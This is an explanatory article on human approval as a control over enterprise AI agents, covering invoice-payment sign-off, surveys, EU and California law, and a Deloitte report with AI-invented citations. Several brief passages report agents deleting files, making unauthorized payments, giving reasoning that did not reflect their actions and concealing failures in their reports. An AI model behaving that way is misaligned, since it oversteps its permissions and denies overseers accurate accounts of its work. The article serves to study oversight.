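# Human approval as the main control on enterprise AI outputs and transactions, and its limits

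## What human approval of AI work is

Human approval of AI work is a person's decision to let an AI system's output be used or its proposed action go ahead. For example, an accountant might read a language model's draft report before sending it to a client, or a finance manager might press a button to approve a payment before software sends it to a supplier. Companies use these approvals to guard against AI mistakes. Banks and finance departments have long wanted a second person to release any payment that a colleague prepared, and much of what people now expect from human checks on AI comes from that practice.

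Human approval has become a more pressing subject with AI agents, which are systems that build on a language model, carry out several steps by themselves and act through tools such as payment, email or database software. An agent can take the next step that a chatbot, which only returns text, leaves to its user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists risks such as agents silently deleting files, making private data public and carrying out unauthorized financial transactions.

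A hypothetical firm uses an AI agent to process 10,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, books it to an account and prepares the payment. All the firm's numbers are illustrative, but the task is ordinary for an accounts department. A person can approve the agent's work in quite different ways.

### Output review and action sign-off

In output review, a person checks what the AI produced, such as a report, an answer or code, before anyone uses or sends it. In action sign-off, an agent must wait for a person to approve one specific action, such as a payment. At the invoice firm, a controller does output review when she reads the agent's monthly summary of supplier spending, and action sign-off when she releases a $4,200 payment to a supplier.

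In output review, a person checks finished work, such as a report. The reviewer can reread it, compare it with its sources and correct it, and a mistake in it does no harm until someone relies on it. For action sign-off, the reviewer sees only a proposed action and has to work out what will follow from it, but can stop it before it has any effect.

GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, makes a similar distinction between preventive controls, which avoid an unwanted event, and detective controls, which discover and correct one afterwards. GAO advises managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally more cost-effective and work well against fraud and improper payments. Action sign-off is preventive. Output review is preventive only if it takes place before the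 agent acts, and the agent has often acted already. Suppose the invoice agent reports that it paid 312 invoices without exceptions, but one payment went to the wrong bank account. A reviewer could find the report clear, complete and well written after the money had already been sent.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs does not reliably catch agents' errors, and that someone has to assess what an agent does while it runs. Approval also has to come before an agent does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request made afterward "notification rather than control".

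Some work requires approval of both an output and an action. A developer who reads a script that an agent wrote is reviewing an output. Whether to let the agent run that script on the firm's live supplier database is a separate decision with its own consequences, and reading the code carefully does not settle it.

### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for all of this, but people use it loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test based on what happens if the person does nothing. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its result without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but the person can step in to prevent, change or override the result. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

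The test separates cases that look almost identical on a screen. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts if a human approves at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6. The levels are adjacent, but Baum and Laux regard the difference as one of kind, and the invoice firm shows why. If each payment needs the controller's approval and she is ill for a day, payments are delayed. If payments leave at five o'clock unless she objects, they all go out that day, including any that are wrong.

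What happens when nobody responds is therefore a good sign of whether a firm's approval step is a gate. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, includes a sample program for approving expenses. The program checks an expense, waits up to seven days and processes it only after someone approves it. If nobody answers, the program raises an error and escalates to a manager, so the approval is a gate. If the program instead paid the expense when the time ran out, the human would be on the loop, even if the guide called the pattern human-in-the-loop.

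People on the loop do several jobs. The controller might watch payments on a dashboard as they leave, audit last week's payments every Monday, or set a cap in advance on what the agent may pay any one supplier. Baum and Laux call these synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory involvement. Only the controller at the dashboard can step in on a particular payment before it takes effect. The Monday audit changes how the agent handles later invoices, and the cap limits what it can do. The same person can be in the loop for one part of a process and on the loop for another, for instance if the agent books invoices to accounts by itself but needs her approval to pay them.

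*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses the term differently, reserving "human in the loop" for arrangements in which agents make most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. Under Baum and Laux's test, those routine decisions have no human in the loop. A buyer who hears the phrase from a vendor should therefore ask which actions, if any, can go ahead without a person's decision.

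Almost all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that having people in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to on the loop. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that people there sign off on transactions that agents initiate, and that the company delegates more as its trust in the agents grows. Firms are also under practical pressure to make this shift because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them.

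Requiring human approval does not guarantee that anyone reviews the work. Baum and Laux point out that a person who clicks "approve" on every decision without real judgment is in the loop but provides no oversight, and that a well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect a firm better. That seems right, but if the bank will not reverse a payment, the monitor has to be able to act before the money leaves.

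### The maker-checker rule

Action sign-off comes from the maker-checker rule, under which whoever prepares a transaction may not also release it. This rule applies a wider principle, separation of duties (auditors also say segregation of duties), that no one person should control every key stage of a transaction. GAO calls for different people to authorize transactions, process and record them, review them, and handle the assets involved.

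Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, uses the example of issuing a paper check. One clerk prepares a voucher and assigns it to an account, a supervisor approves the voucher and the account, and a different clerk issues the check. To steal money this way, two clerks and a supervisor would have to conspire. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, but not both for the same voucher. Sandhu proposed that the database enforce this rule. Each voucher's record stores who performed each step, so if Tom prepared a voucher, the system rejects his attempt to issue the check.

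Software of this kind can ensure that a different person signs, but not that the person checked the voucher before signing. Sandhu observed that the paper system depended entirely on "employee vigilance" and audits. The supervisor's vigilance when approving matters just as much once the voucher is electronic.

The accounting profession is now applying this framework to AI largely unchanged. COSO, the committee behind a widely used framework for companies' internal controls, adapted that framework's five components and 17 principles in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) instead of writing a separate one. According to Deloitte's summary, *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the amount of human review, approval and separation of duties should match the risk of each use. This is a sensible starting point, but the maker-checker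 rule was developed for human makers and depends on them more than its wording suggests.

A human maker is accountable and can lose a job or a reputation, or may get a criminal record, which deters a good deal of fraud and carelessness before any checker opens the file. GAO names collusion between employees as the limit of separation of duties. This limit is serious, but an employee takes a risk by proposing collusion to a colleague. An AI agent has no job to lose, and responsibility falls on the people around it. IMDA, the Singapore regulator whose framework for agentic AI appeared in 2026, warns that agents' autonomy and the number of parties involved can make it unclear who those people are.

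A human maker also works slowly enough for a checker to keep up. If a clerk prepares forty vouchers a day, the supervisor has only forty to check, but an agent can prepare a month of invoices overnight. Mitchell and colleagues describe users facing intermediate actions and outputs that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

A supervisor can also ask a human maker why a supplier's bank details changed, and learn something from a vague or nervous answer. An agent will answer too, usually fluently, but its explanation also has to be checked. The research that Mitchell and colleagues review includes agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and agents whose reports concealed failures.

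Sandhu argued that preparation, approval and issue should stay separate even when programs make the decisions, though some of his contemporaries saw no benefit in this. He wanted to keep three separate programs and forbid any one programmer to modify all three, which moves the separation from the people who run the transaction to the people who write the code. The idea suits a fixed rule, such as "pay only if the goods have arrived", better than it suits a language model, because no programmer wrote the particular decision that the model makes.

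It can also be unclear who the maker is. Suppose a clerk tells the agent to pay a batch of invoices and then approves the payments it prepares. The log may list two parties, an agent and a human, but only one person was involved, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI output should also oversee it, and they note that agents' users commonly do both.

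### The four parts of an approval

Any approval has four parts: selecting what a person sees, presenting it, judging it, and carrying out exactly what the person approved. A failure in any part can undo good work in the others.

A firm first decides whether a person will review every item, such as every invoice, or only some. COSO's guidance, as reported in Accounting Today's *COSO releases guidance on internal controls for AI*, recommends confidence thresholds for data that AI extracts from documents, with human review where the system's confidence is low. For agents, IMDA asks for approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Both approaches save effort, but the reviewer cannot catch errors in items she never sees. Under a confidence threshold, for example, an invoice that the agent misreads with high confidence skips review.

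What a reviewer can judge depends on what the approval request shows. In Cloudflare's sample program, the message about a pending expense gives its dollar amount and little else. This is a teaching example, and a real firm would add more. A controller who sees only "$4,200" and an approval button can judge whether the amount is large, but she needs the invoice, the purchase order, proof of delivery and the bank details on file to judge whether the firm owes it.

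When most people speak of a human in the loop, they mean the judgment part of approval. Judgment takes knowledge of the work, time, and the authority to say no. Dan Leiva, an AI consultant, told TechTarget that reviewers must also be able to stop a decision without penalty, or none of them will. To know how well a reviewer judges, a firm has to measure how many wrong items she stops, because her presence alone doesn't show it.

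The system then has to do exactly what the controller approved. If she approves $4,200 to one account and the agent composes the payment again afterwards, the bank may receive a different payment from the one she approved. Cloudflare's sample avoids this by processing the same expense record that it validated before the pause. Paper forms worked similarly because the signature was on the voucher itself. Sandhu noticed that databases tend to separate a record from its history and designed his scheme to keep the two together, as the technical gate for an agent's payments must also do.

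### Counting the errors that get through

Simple arithmetic connects these parts to a result. Let N be the number of invoices a month and p the share that are wrong. At the invoice firm N = 10,000 and p = 1%, so the agent prepares 100 wrong payments a month. Let s be the coverage of errors, the share of all wrong items that reach a reviewer at all, and let d be the catch rate, the share of the wrong items put before a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Of the N × p wrong invoices, a share s reaches the reviewer, and she stops a share d of those. What remains gets paid:

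**wrong invoices paid = N × p × (1 − s × d)**

In the simplest case a person reviews every invoice, so s = 1. If she catches four wrong invoices in five, d = 0.8, and the firm makes 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 20 wrong payments. Without review it would have made 100, so review stops 80. That takes 10,000 decisions, or 125 for each wrong payment stopped.

Selection sets s, the share of wrong invoices that the firm reviews, while presentation and judgment together set d. A random fifth of all invoices will contain about a fifth of the errors, so s is about 0.2, but a well-chosen fifth can contain far more. Because the formula multiplies s by d, a high value of one cannot make up for a low value of the other. For example, a perfect reviewer who sees only half of the wrong invoices still lets the other 50 through.

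The formula counts invoices, not dollars, so a duplicate $30 courier bill counts as much as a $300,000 payment to a fraudster. It uses one fixed value for d, although some errors are much easier to spot than others and catch rates can fall as the number of approvals grows. It also assumes that the fourth part of the approval works, so that stopped payments stay stopped and approved payments go out unchanged.

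It also leaves out the 9,900 correct invoices, some of which reviewers reject. If the controller wrongly rejects 2% of them (198 invoices) along with the 80 bad ones, fewer than three in ten of her rejections concern a real error. Someone has to investigate every rejection, write to suppliers who did nothing wrong and pay them late.

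## How much firms rely on human approval, and why

Most of the evidence on how many firms use human approval comes from surveys of executives. Every quarter, KPMG asks leaders of US companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue how they manage the risks of AI agents. One possible answer is a human-in-the-loop approach in which a person "validates outputs but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". About a fifth of leaders chose it in early 2025, and more than half did in the first two quarters of 2026.

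Human approval is therefore common among large US firms. But the answer describes output review, so the figures are only limited evidence of who controls an agent's payments and purchases.

### KPMG's quarterly figures

In its survey for the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked 130 leaders which risk measures their organization was putting in place for AI agents "in the next 6 to 12 months". The answers therefore mix current practice with plans. Only 11% of these organizations had deployed agents and 65% were still piloting them, so a firm could choose output validation before it had deployed any agents.

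| Quarter | Leaders surveyed | A person validates outputs | Organizations deploying agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 130 | 22% | 11% |
| Q2 2025 | — | 25% | 33% |
| Q3 2025 | 130 | 42% | 42% |
| Q4 2025 | 130 | no comparable figure | 26% |
| Q1 2026 | 237 | 57% or 63% | 54% |
| Q2 2026 | 204 | 52% | 53% |
| Q3 2026 | — | no figure in KPMG's summary | 62% |

The two earliest values come from later publications. KPMG published the 22% a year later in the press release *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), and the 25% as a comparison in its third-quarter slides, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025). For the fourth quarter, KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reports only that "nearly half" of firms use human-in-the-loop controls in high-risk workflows, which is a different measure. That release also gives a sample of 130 leaders, but its data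 tables add up to 305 answers.

KPMG published two different figures for the share of organizations requiring human validation of AI agent outputs in the first quarter of 2026. Its press release gives 63%, while the slides for the same survey, KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), give 57%, and neither document explains the difference. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported "nearly 60%", which fits the slides better. The 57% figure is safer to use because the slides show it with the full wording of the answer. The 63% figure has been repeated more widely. KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) cites Fortune magazine for it, so a reader could mistake it for independent confirmation of KPMG's own number.

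The choice between 57% and 63% affects the trend. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) reports 52% for the next quarter. With random samples of 237 and 204 people, a gap of up to about nine percentage points could easily arise by chance. A fall from 57% to 52% is well within that range, but a fall from 63% is just outside it. The claim that firms began to retreat from human review in the spring of 2026 therefore relies on the doubtful 63% figure. The rise from 22% to more than half is too large for chance to explain, although KPMG's respondents are not a random sample of firms and may differ from quarter to quarter.

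Part of that rise probably reflects wider use of agents, since a firm has little reason to plan reviews of agents it does not use. But deployment tripled between the first and second quarters of 2025, while the share planning to validate outputs barely moved.

### What output review leaves open

The hypothetical firm with 10,000 supplier invoices a month could honestly choose KPMG's answer if its controller reads the agent's monthly spending summary, even though nobody signs off on payments. But she sees no wrong payment before the money leaves, so the coverage of errors, s, is zero for payments. The formula gives 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0 × d) = 100 wrong payments, the same as with no reviewer.

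Some leaders may have understood "outputs" more broadly, to include batches of proposed payments that a person validates before they go to the bank. KPMG's respondents also evidently chose several measures, because the shares for a single quarter add up to far more than 100%. The survey results don't distinguish a company that only reads reports from one that reviews most outputs and also requires sign-off on large transfers.

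Another of KPMG's survey results comes closer to measuring sign-off on actions. In early 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, 43% of organizations barred agents from acting autonomously in defined high-risk uses. KPMG's *Executive Insights* reports that 49% prohibited autonomous decisions in defined high-risk scenarios in the third quarter of 2026. In those cases, a person or a fixed rule has to decide. But each firm sets its own definition of "high-risk", and a $4,200 supplier payment may well not meet it.

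### Zapier's survey on approving actions

Zapier, which sells software that automates work across business applications, commissioned a survey that asked about actions more directly. In *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, Gillespie (2026) reports the answers of 518 US directors, vice presidents and top executives surveyed in the first week of July 2026. At 26% of their companies, people approve every AI action that is feasible to review manually, and at another 29% they approve most actions. A further 30% let AI work autonomously on most tasks and step in only for high-stakes actions, and 15% run AI tasks without any human approval.

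In total, 55% of these executives report approval of most or all actions. The similarity to KPMG's 52% is a coincidence, because Zapier asked about approving actions, while KPMG's figure is for validating outputs without overseeing each action. The word "feasible" also makes Zapier's strictest answer less strict than it sounds. If a company's agent takes 10,000 actions a month and its staff can review only 500, the company could truthfully choose that answer while approving only those 500.

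Zapier's sample probably overrepresents companies that supervise their AI. To qualify, a company needed at least 100 employees and a documented AI governance policy covering at least one area, such as permitted tools or data handling. The survey therefore excludes firms that adopted agents without a written policy, which seem the least likely to have an approval step. Even in this group, nearly half of the companies require human approval only for high-stakes work or not at all.

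Gillespie also reports what companies base their approval rules on. The most common basis is regulatory or compliance requirements (66%). Companies also use department or function (62%), whether an action can be undone (52%), and thresholds for dollar value or business impact (49%).

A transaction's dollar value doesn't show how easily it can be reversed. A firm that looks only at dollar value would send a person a $30,000 order that the supplier lets it cancel tomorrow, but let through a $900 payment to a new bank account that may be impossible to recover. Since only about half of the companies use either test, many must have rules that ignore at least one of these dangers.

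Executives are personally more comfortable with AI than the approval rules might suggest. In the survey, 79% would let AI update a customer record without telling them first, and 60% would let it approve a budget line under $1,000. Gillespie concludes that most executives want a human involved once AI handles the budget. The 60% figure is evidence against this for small sums, and she reports no figure for larger ones.

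Of the executives, 38% say their company has suffered negative consequences after using AI tools without human review. Among these, 54% spent significant time correcting or redoing work, 39% had delayed or lost revenue, and 36% faced legal, regulatory or compliance consequences. These experiences would give a manager good reason to add a reviewer, but they do not show how much a reviewer would have helped, because the survey has no comparable figure for AI work that people did review.

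Among executives whose organizations had AI-related problems, 49% say their workplace has too much oversight of AI workflows, compared with 9% of other executives. Gillespie suggests that heavy oversight may lead to rubber-stamping, or that people may notice more failures in systems they watch closely. The oversight could also be a response to the problems. For example, a company that lost money to an unsupervised agent may have added so many approval steps that its executives now complain about them. A single survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

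Gillespie goes further and asserts that companies approving every action they feasibly can get no better output than those that step in only for high-stakes work. Her article contains no measure of output quality for either group, so this is an opinion. It also favors the commercial interests of a company whose product requires human approval only where the customer chooses.

### Most relied on, or among the most common?

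KPMG says that in the second quarter of 2026, human validation of outputs was the top approach to managing AI agent risk for the second consecutive quarter. That is accurate as a ranking of the answers to its own survey. In the first quarter, 57% of respondents chose human validation, and no other measure on KPMG's slide passed 44%.

Output validation, one form of human oversight, moved to the top of KPMG's ranking in 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it came last among the four measures on KPMG's slide, at 42%. Buying agents from trusted technology providers came first at 74%, followed by keeping agents away from sensitive data without human oversight (63%) and requiring human-in-the-loop oversight because the firm was not yet comfortable with autonomous agents (61%). Two of the three more popular answers also involved a person, so human oversight in a broad sense was already widespread.

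Even if human approval consistently ranked first, that would not show that firms rely on it most, because these surveys count the firms that use a control, while reliance depends on how much damage would follow if the control failed. A company might list human review, spending caps and fraud screening, but depend almost entirely on the caps. To measure reliance, researchers would need to know how many errors each control stops and what gets through when one is missing, and neither KPMG nor Zapier asked about this.

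The companies behind the surveys also have a commercial interest in the subject. KPMG advises firms on AI governance, and Zapier offers a feature that pauses an automated workflow until a person responds. That interest affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in a headline, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

The results may not carry over to smaller firms either, because KPMG's US series covers only organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, where agents are spreading fastest. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organizations of that size were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22%.

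The data indicate that human approval is among the most common controls on AI agents. In the first half of 2026, large US firms in KPMG's survey named output review more often than any other control. Firms may also rely on human approval more than on any other control, but nobody has measured this.

Many firms also seem to have adopted the principle of human approval before working out the details. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories, only 35% describe their organization as very clear on where people should override, review or correct AI outputs. About as many say it is very clear how easily staff can pause an AI-driven decision. In the US survey for the same quarter, a third of leaders say that overrides happen case by case, without formal criteria. An invoice reviewer at such a firm would have to decide for herself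 what justifies stopping a payment.

### Why firms choose it

The most important reason is probably accountability. When a payment goes wrong, a business's owners, auditors and customers want to know who decided to make it, and they cannot discipline, question or sue an agent. An approval records who authorized the payment and when. KPMG argues that firms should specify who sets an agent's boundaries, who validates its results and who steps in when agents work across teams. Otherwise, it warns, decisions move faster while it becomes less clear who is responsible for them.

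The argument is sound but incomplete, because the approver and the accountable person are often different people. In KPMG's US survey for the second quarter of 2026, 32% of leaders place accountability for decisions that AI informs or executes with the chief executive or executive committee, 34% with another named top executive, and only 14% with the leader of a business unit. A chief financial officer who answers for supplier payments will not read 10,000 invoices. Someone below her will, and a firm that wants real accountability has to decide in advance which mistakes that reviewer answers for and which fall to the executive who designed the process, chose the agent and set how many invoices one person should check.

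KPMG also links clear accountability to better business results. In its global survey, 14% of organizations with clear executive accountability report an established return on their AI investment, compared with 4% of the rest. These results are self-reported, and the correlation may exist because well-run companies are better at both assigning responsibility and making money from software. The comparison also concerns executives' accountability in general, not human approval of particular outputs.

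Human approval also fits the controls that companies already have. A finance department that follows the maker-checker rule already has approvers, spending limits and an audit trail. Putting an agent in the maker's place requires few changes to the policy manual, and an auditor will recognize the arrangement. That familiarity is valuable, even though an agent lacks much of what made a human maker safe to work with.

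Human approval is also easy to set up. A developer can add a step that pauses a workflow and sends someone a message in far less time than it takes to build tests that show when an agent's judgment is reliable. Many automation products, including Zapier's, offer this step as a ready-made feature. This makes approval attractive for a pilot, when the agent handles, say, thirty invoices a week and nobody yet knows how it fails. The reviewers' work comes later and grows with the number of items.

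Human approval, the control that firms in KPMG's US survey for the second quarter of 2026 chose most often, depends on skills that many of them say are hard to find. In the survey, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as judgment and knowing when to escalate, among the biggest challenges in deploying agents. Only data readiness and access ranked higher, at 58%.

Firms also use human approval to build trust. A business can tell customers that a person checks every loan refusal or every message before it goes out, and many customers will find that reassuring. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports why employees resist agents, with trust and ethical considerations at 53% and added workload or complexity at 51%, up from 28% a quarter earlier. An approval step could ease the first concern but worsen the second, since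 the employees who worry about a careless agent may also have to check its work.

### What the law asks of the reviewer

Regulation is the most common basis for approval rules in Zapier's survey. In KPMG's US survey, the most common trigger for overriding an AI output is a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements, at 47%. But the laws that call for human oversight differ considerably, and few require a person to approve each action.

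Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

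Most of these are powers to intervene. Article 14 generally calls for at least what Baum and Laux call a switch, so a person on the loop could satisfy it if she can act in time. For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. This stricter requirement is a gate that needs two people's approval, and it closely resembles the maker-checker rule.

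These duties do not yet apply. The EU had planned to apply the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A firm that cites Article 14 as its reason for human review in 2026 is preparing for a future obligation.

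Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

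European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token human step, such as clicking a button, does not stop a decision from being "solely" automated. They ask for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores predicting whether people would repay. Lenders used the scores to decide on loans, and SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions itself. The court held that producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The process can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a person at the lender makes the final decision, if that person largely follows the score. A company that wants to rely on its reviewers in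 such a case needs evidence that they sometimes disagree with the machine and that their disagreement changes the outcome.

California has written a similar test into its privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which businesses must comply with from January 2027. A person counts as involved in a significant decision, such as hiring or dismissal, only if they know how to interpret the system's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The state's legislators also passed Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human reviewer would have had to look at other evidence too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, but a ban on AI-only firing decisions was proposed again in 2026.

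Financial regulators leave more of the design to firms. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, opened a consultation on guidelines for AI risk management. It proposed that institutions scale their controls, including human oversight, to the impact and complexity of each use of AI and how far they rely on it. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists AI agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk in its 2026 oversight report, and suggests that firms consider where to place a human in the loop. The report creates no new duties, but brokerage firms already have a duty to supervise their business, which FINRA applies whatever technology they use.

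The EU rules would not normally require a person at the invoice firm to approve its agent's payments. Paying suppliers is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, and the GDPR protects individuals, so Article 22 does not cover most suppliers, though a self-employed designer whose invoice the agent refuses might have a claim. These rules therefore explain human approval better in hiring and lending than in accounts payable, where the pressure comes from auditors, the risk of fraud and, for US-listed companies, the duty to maintain internal controls over financial reporting.

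### Ben Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, concludes that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that these policies assign to them, contrary to what legislators and managers assume when they require it. He compared the expectations in 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice.

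Green argues that such a policy can then do more harm than having none. An agency can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the caseworker who has the final say, which makes it harder for critics to object even though her review is not a working safeguard. When the algorithm produces a bad decision, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker for failing to catch the error, although they chose the algorithm and she may have had neither the time nor the information to question it.

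He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, before adopting the algorithm. The public or its representatives should then be able to review that justification and reject it.

Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people often cannot escape, and before companies had agents that could make payments. A supplier with a late payment can complain or take its business elsewhere, which someone refused a welfare benefit cannot do. But blame can easily shift in the same way at a company. Suppose the controller at the invoice firm reviews all 10,000 invoices, catches 80 of the 100 wrong ones and approves the other 20. If management judges her by those 20, she takes the blame for the agent's errors, even though management set the volume she had to review, and nobody asks why the agent produced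 100 wrong payments.

Defenders of oversight rules can reply that a duty to review at least makes someone answerable. Without that duty, the vendor may blame the customer, the customer may blame the model, and an injured person may find that nobody was required to review the case. A named reviewer can explain the decision and correct it, and a court can ask what she knew. The duty also gives her a reason to insist on more time or better information.

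The strength of this reply depends on whether the reviewer has real authority. The European guidelines, the SCHUFA ruling and California's regulations all move toward a test of what the reviewer could actually do, and so incorporate part of Green's criticism. None of them generally requires a firm to prove, before relying on a reviewer, that she catches errors at an acceptable rate. A firm could test this voluntarily by planting known errors among the invoices and recording how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the executive who approved the arrangement should be held accountable for relying on it.

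## Checking AI output before it is used

A firm can measure how many mistakes its reviewer misses by planting errors in the AI output she checks. To understand why she misses them, the firm has to look at how she checks. Output review has five steps: choosing what to check, comparing it with sources, judging it, correcting it and releasing it.

Suppose the invoice firm's agent also writes a report for the board on supplier spending and payment fraud, and the controller has an afternoon to review it. She can't check every sentence, so she picks the statements that would do the most damage if wrong, such as the total the firm owes or a recommendation to drop a supplier, and checks each one against the ledger or the cited study.

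A reviewer may find a figure in the source documents and still disagree with the report's interpretation of it. For example, spending on rent may have doubled in March only because the firm paid two months at once, in which case the agent's warning about rising rents is wrong. Recognizing this takes knowledge of the business that no source document contains. When the reviewer corrects the passage, she also has to correct the chart and the recommendation that depend on it. If she asks the agent to make the changes, she needs to compare the two versions, because the agent may alter other passages too.

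The board should then receive the version she checked. People often polish a document after its review, and if they use AI to shorten a summary or tidy the references, the board receives text that nobody has reviewed.

### Reading and verifying

One paragraph of the report, on payment fraud, cites five sources. The controller can read it in a minute and tell whether it makes sense and agrees with what she knows. To verify it, she has to find all five sources, locate the relevant passages and compare them with the text. If each source takes six minutes, that is half an hour's work. At that rate, she would need ten hours to verify twenty such paragraphs, which she could read in twenty minutes.

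Plausibility was a better guide to accuracy when people wrote the drafts. A complete reference, with an author, journal and page numbers, suggested that someone had looked the work up, because inventing one took effort and dishonesty. A language model generates likely text, so a reference it invents can look as complete as a real one.

A reviewer can often establish within a minute whether a cited source exists. Checking whether it supports the claim takes longer, and judging whether it is sound and represents the wider evidence fairly may take an expert several hours. Even a firm that can't have an expert review every citation can nearly always check that the sources exist.

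An experiment with AI reviewers suggests that reviewers find more errors when they are told to verify. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two language models reviewed research manuscripts with 145 known errors. They detected 12.1% of the errors under an ordinary prompt and 22.2% under a prompt that asked for verification, so they still missed more than three quarters. People may respond differently, but a firm that only asks its staff to "review" a document should not assume that they will verify it.

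### Errors that survive a careful reading

| Error | Example in the board report | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Freight costs $1.2 million on page 2 and $1.4 million on page 7 | Careful reading |
| Wrong format | A total in euros instead of dollars | Careful reading or a software rule |
| False statement on a familiar subject | A supplier that the firm dropped last year appears as current | Reading by someone who knows the business |
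| Invented source | A study of payment fraud that nobody wrote | Looking up the source |
| Real source, wrong claim | A real study that found the opposite | Reading the source |
| Correct-looking figure from the wrong table | Last year's freight total in place of this year's | Comparing the figure with the ledger |
| Omission | No mention of a supplier that is suing the firm | A list, made beforehand, of what the report should contain |

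Omissions are particularly hard to find because there is nothing on the page to question. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. Litvak tested AI reviewers, but *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes, reports that clinicians have a similar difficulty recognizing what is missing from a note.

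A specialist may notice an invented source, such as an unfamiliar book attributed to a colleague, but experts can also miss them. Fortune (2026) reported that papers with invented citations had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, which sells citation-checking software, found the citations. Peer reviewers mostly judge a paper's methods and results, so probably nobody in the process was responsible for looking up the references.

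### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the IT system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and in August a welfare academic told a journalist that it contained many errors.

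The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released files containing the journalist's questions. Deloitte's report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, one of them on five pages. It also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that nobody could find, and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had used Carney's article to support a point about software architecture, although Carney was arguing against overly restrictive welfare conditions. Paoli (2025) also reported a fabricated quote from a federal court judgment.

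Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) released. At the end of the project, staff had given a generative AI tool the full list of sources and used it to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte wrote that its staff had been trained on the importance of checking all output against source materials, and that a review of this output had "corrected some errors" but had not found them all.

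Six weeks later, the chief executive of Deloitte Australia accepted in a letter of apology that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This and the firm's earlier account can both be true if someone read the AI's output without comparing it with the sources, but Deloitte did not explain in either letter how anyone had checked the citations.

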